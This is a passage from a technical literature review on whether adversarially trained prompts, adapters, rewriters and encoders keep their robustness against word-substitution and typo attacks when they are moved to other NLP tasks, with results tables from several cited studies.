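No one seems to have published a test of an adversarially trained adapter, soft prompt or prefix on a different task, such as moving one from sentiment to inference. PlugAT's exchange was between two datasets of film reviews with the same two labels, so it doesn't test transfer to a different task.

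Research on ordinary soft prompts gives some idea of what to expect from adversarially trained ones. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, trained prompts for 17 tasks of six types and reused each on the other tasks without further training. Prompts generally worked well on tasks of the same type. With RoBERTa-large, a prompt trained on IMDB did better on a smaller film-review dataset than the prompt trained on that dataset. On tasks of a different type, prompts often did no better than random vectors, although with T5-XXL some prompts for question answering and summarisation helped with sentiment tasks.

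Su and colleagues also trained a network to convert prompts for RoBERTa-large into prompts for T5-XXL. After the network trained on laptop reviews, the SST-2 prompt it converted scored 89.3%, compared with 49.0% for a random prompt. On MNLI, the converted prompt scored 32.4% and a random one 31.8%.

The best predictor of transfer was the extent to which two prompts activated the same units in the model's feed-forward layers. The distance between the prompt vectors was a weaker predictor. Su and colleagues conclude that a prompt works by stimulating abilities the model already has.

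A prefix like Yang and Liu's, which has to learn the task and the defence together, would therefore probably fail on a different task. PlugAT has a better chance because the classifier it joins already performs the new task. But its module was trained on sentiment labels and may have learned corrections that only make sense for sentiment. Su and colleagues ran no attacks, so their results are evidence only about whether the task part of a prompt transfers.

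### Defences that change the text first

The closest cross-task experiment on robustness uses a separate model that rewrites each text before it is passed to the classifier. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) describes a 220-million-parameter T5 model trained to undo TextFooler's edits. The training data paired each altered text, including intermediate versions from the attack's search, with the original. It also included unaltered texts, which the model had to leave unchanged.

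Gupta and colleagues trained a rewriter on SST-2 and put it in front of BERT classifiers for three other datasets. They report 100% minus the attack success rate, which is slightly higher than accuracy under attack:

| Classifier | No rewriter | Rewriter trained on SST-2 | Rewriter trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 10.7% | 29.3% | 21.1% |
| AG News | 18.2% | 30.8% | 73.0% |
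| MNLI | 1.1% | 2.8% | 16.1% |

The rewriter trained on SST-2 did better on Movie Reviews, another dataset of film-review sentiment, than the rewriter trained on Movie Reviews itself. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to SST-2's larger training set, which has about 67,000 texts against 10,000. On AG News, the SST-2 rewriter achieved 12.6 points, or 23% of the 54.8 achieved by a rewriter trained on news. On MNLI, it achieved 1.7 of 15.0 points, or 11%. Gupta and colleagues reasonably emphasise that any transfer to news is surprising, but most of the protection was lost.

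A rewriter should be easier to move than a prefix because its output is ordinary text that any classifier can take as input, whereas a prefix trained for BERT's internal vectors has no obvious meaning in RoBERTa. The same SST-2 rewriter also protected RoBERTa, raising its score from 5.0% to 25.1%. The AG News and MNLI results are therefore a reason to be cautious about moving a prefix between tasks, though the two defences work too differently for the percentages to predict how well a prefix would transfer.

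Some of the rewriter's skill doesn't depend on a particular task. Gupta and colleagues took 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, replaced 15% of the words with neighbours from a set of word vectors, and trained the model to restore the originals. This step, done before the usual training, raised the model's score under attack by more than 2.5 points. A module could start with similar training on unlabelled text.

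A fixed encoding can defend against misspellings across tasks. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) clustered 100,000 common words, mostly by grouping words that can produce the same typo. They replaced every word or recognised typo with the most frequent word in its cluster, then fine-tuned BERT on the result. The attacker could make one edit inside every word but could not change its first or last letter.

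Jones and colleagues used the same clusters for six GLUE tasks, including sentiment, paraphrase and inference. Robust accuracy, which counts a text as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted combination of typos, averaged 71.3%. Ordinary BERT averaged 6.6%, even though it was tested with a much weaker search. Average clean accuracy fell from 86.2% to 76.1%, but the drop varied by task. It was 3.9 points on MRPC and 15.5 on MNLI, presumably because inference depends more on exact wording. On RTE, robust accuracy was 49.8%, about what guessing would achieve. They also had to retrain the classifier for each task, so only the defence can be reused, not the finished classifier.

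### Making the shared encoder robust

Developers can instead adversarially train the encoder that all the classifiers share. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) gives this approach a theoretical basis by proving that a linear classifier's robustness is bounded by that of its underlying representation.

A simple case shows why. Suppose an encoder turns a text into a vector z, and a linear classifier scores each label i as w_i · z. If no permitted edit moves z by more than r, no edit can change the difference between the scores of labels i and j by more than

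‖w_i − w_j‖ · r

If the correct label leads by 1.2, the two weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2, and r is 0.5, an attack can reduce the lead by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, so the label stays the same. This argument holds whatever the labels mean, but it assumes the encoder is unchanged, so it no longer applies directly once someone inserts an adapter or prefix that changes z.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained the text encoder of CLIP in this way. Their method, LEAF, updates all the encoder's weights and uses no task labels. It minimises

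Σ_i max_{S′} ‖f₀(S_i) − f_θ(S′)‖²

where f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the one in training, and S′ is a version of the caption S_i with at most k character edits. The new encoder thus has to give a misspelled caption nearly the same vector that the old one gave the correct caption. Anything built for the old encoder can then use the new one without retraining.

LEAF trains its main models on 80,000 captions with k = 1. To find a damaging edit, it tries a space at 50 random positions and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the one with the highest loss. On a smaller CLIP model, this search took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 captions, while the fastest version of Charmer took 15.2 seconds and gave almost the same robustness. LEAF also rejects edits that create a new English word. Without that rule, the encoder became more robust to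 typos, but CLIP's accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues then used CLIP to classify AG News stories without training on any of them. They attacked it with Charmer, allowing one edit per text. These are the results for three sizes of model, all with a robust image encoder:

| CLIP model | Clean, original text encoder | Clean, LEAF | Attacked, original text encoder | Attacked, LEAF |
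|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 78.7% | 78.0% | 44.5% | 63.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 70.7% | 72.3% | 37.5% | 53.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 66.4% | 66.7% | 32.9% | 46.3% |

Training the smallest of these models on random edits raised its accuracy under attack by 9.9 points, about half the 18.7-point gain from the full method, which searches for damaging edits.

The same encoder helped with quite different tasks. When photographs were searched by caption under a one-character attack, the right picture came first 45.1% of the time with robust encoders, compared with 37.3% for the original model. Image generators that used LEAF's encoder also followed misspelled captions more closely. This transfer is much broader than any shown for a module, but it is limited to character edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out word substitution because such attacks often change a sentence's meaning.

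LEAF's applications use the encoder without further training, but classifiers usually need more training, which could undo the robustness. In *RobustSentEmbed*, Rafiei Asl, Panzade and colleagues (2024) tested this with BERT. They first trained the encoder, without task labels, to give a sentence and its perturbed version similar vectors, and to help a second network detect replaced words. They then fine-tuned it on seven datasets for sentiment, paraphrase and inference.

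TextFooler succeeded against these classifiers 37.1% of the time on average, compared with 72.6% for classifiers built on SimCSE, a similar encoder with no adversarial training. The gain was about as large on inference, where the success rate on MNLI fell from 68.5% to 34.2%, as on sentiment, where the rate on SST-2 fell from 71.5% to 35.8%. The attack seems to have been fairly mild, since TextFooler succeeded about 99% of the time against Gupta and colleagues' undefended MNLI classifier. Even so, the protection persisted after fine-tuning on several kinds of task. Freezing such an encoder and training ordinary adapters on it would be a worthwhile test of whether adapters preserve the protection too.

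### Fine-tuning on one dataset before another

Earlier training on a related dataset can also make a classifier easier to attack. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues studied this in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), using datasets of hate speech, political bias and gender bias. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples from a target dataset, either directly or after training on 12,000 examples from one of the other two. Neither version had adversarial training.

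They attacked both versions with TextFooler and A2T. Three targets, two possible earlier datasets and two attacks give 12 comparisons per model:

| Model | Training method | Comparisons in which earlier training raised attack success |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | All weights | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-large | All weights | 9 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-base | All weights | 12 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | All weights | 8 of 12 |
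| GPT-2 | All weights | 10 of 12 |
| GPT-2 medium | All weights | 11 of 12 |
| GPT-2 large | All weights | 6 of 12 |
| GPT-2 XL | LoRA | 9 of 12 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion weights | LoRA | 5 of 12 |
| Gemma, 2 billion weights | LoRA | 7 of 12 |

Some changes were large. When BERT-base was trained on political bias before gender bias, A2T's success rate rose from 25.4% to 39.0% and TextFooler's from 61.8% to 77.3%, while clean accuracy hardly changed. With RoBERTa-large, the same sequence raised A2T's success rate from 26.9% to 32.1% but lowered TextFooler's from 73.8% to 61.3%. For Gemma, training on hate speech before political bias reduced A2T's success rate from 53.0% to 35.5% and TextFooler's from 82.4% to 67.7%. Many of the other differences are only one or two percentage points, too small to detect reliably with a test set of 1,000 texts.

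Attack success rose in 80% of the comparisons that used full fine-tuning and 58% of those that used LoRA. Turbal and colleagues suggest that forgetting may matter less with LoRA because the pretrained weights stay frozen. But they used LoRA only for the largest models, and larger models also tended to lose less robustness under full fine-tuning. GPT-2 XL with LoRA did worse by this measure than GPT-2 large without it, so the results don't separate the effect of freezing from that of size.

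The models with earlier training were also trained on more examples in total, 12,600 compared with 600 for the others, so more training of any kind might have raised attack success. Training a third version on 12,600 examples from the target dataset would show whether the change of dataset matters.

Turbal and colleagues also trained models on the three datasets in sequence, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the data. They report that this improved robustness, but some of the numbers can't be right. For GPT-2 large under TextFooler, all the results with and without adversarial training are identical. For BERT on hate speech, the reported clean accuracy of 78.3% and accuracy under attack of 30.4% imply an attack success rate of about 61%, but they report 87.1%. These runs are therefore poor evidence on whether adversarial training on one dataset protects a classifier on the next.
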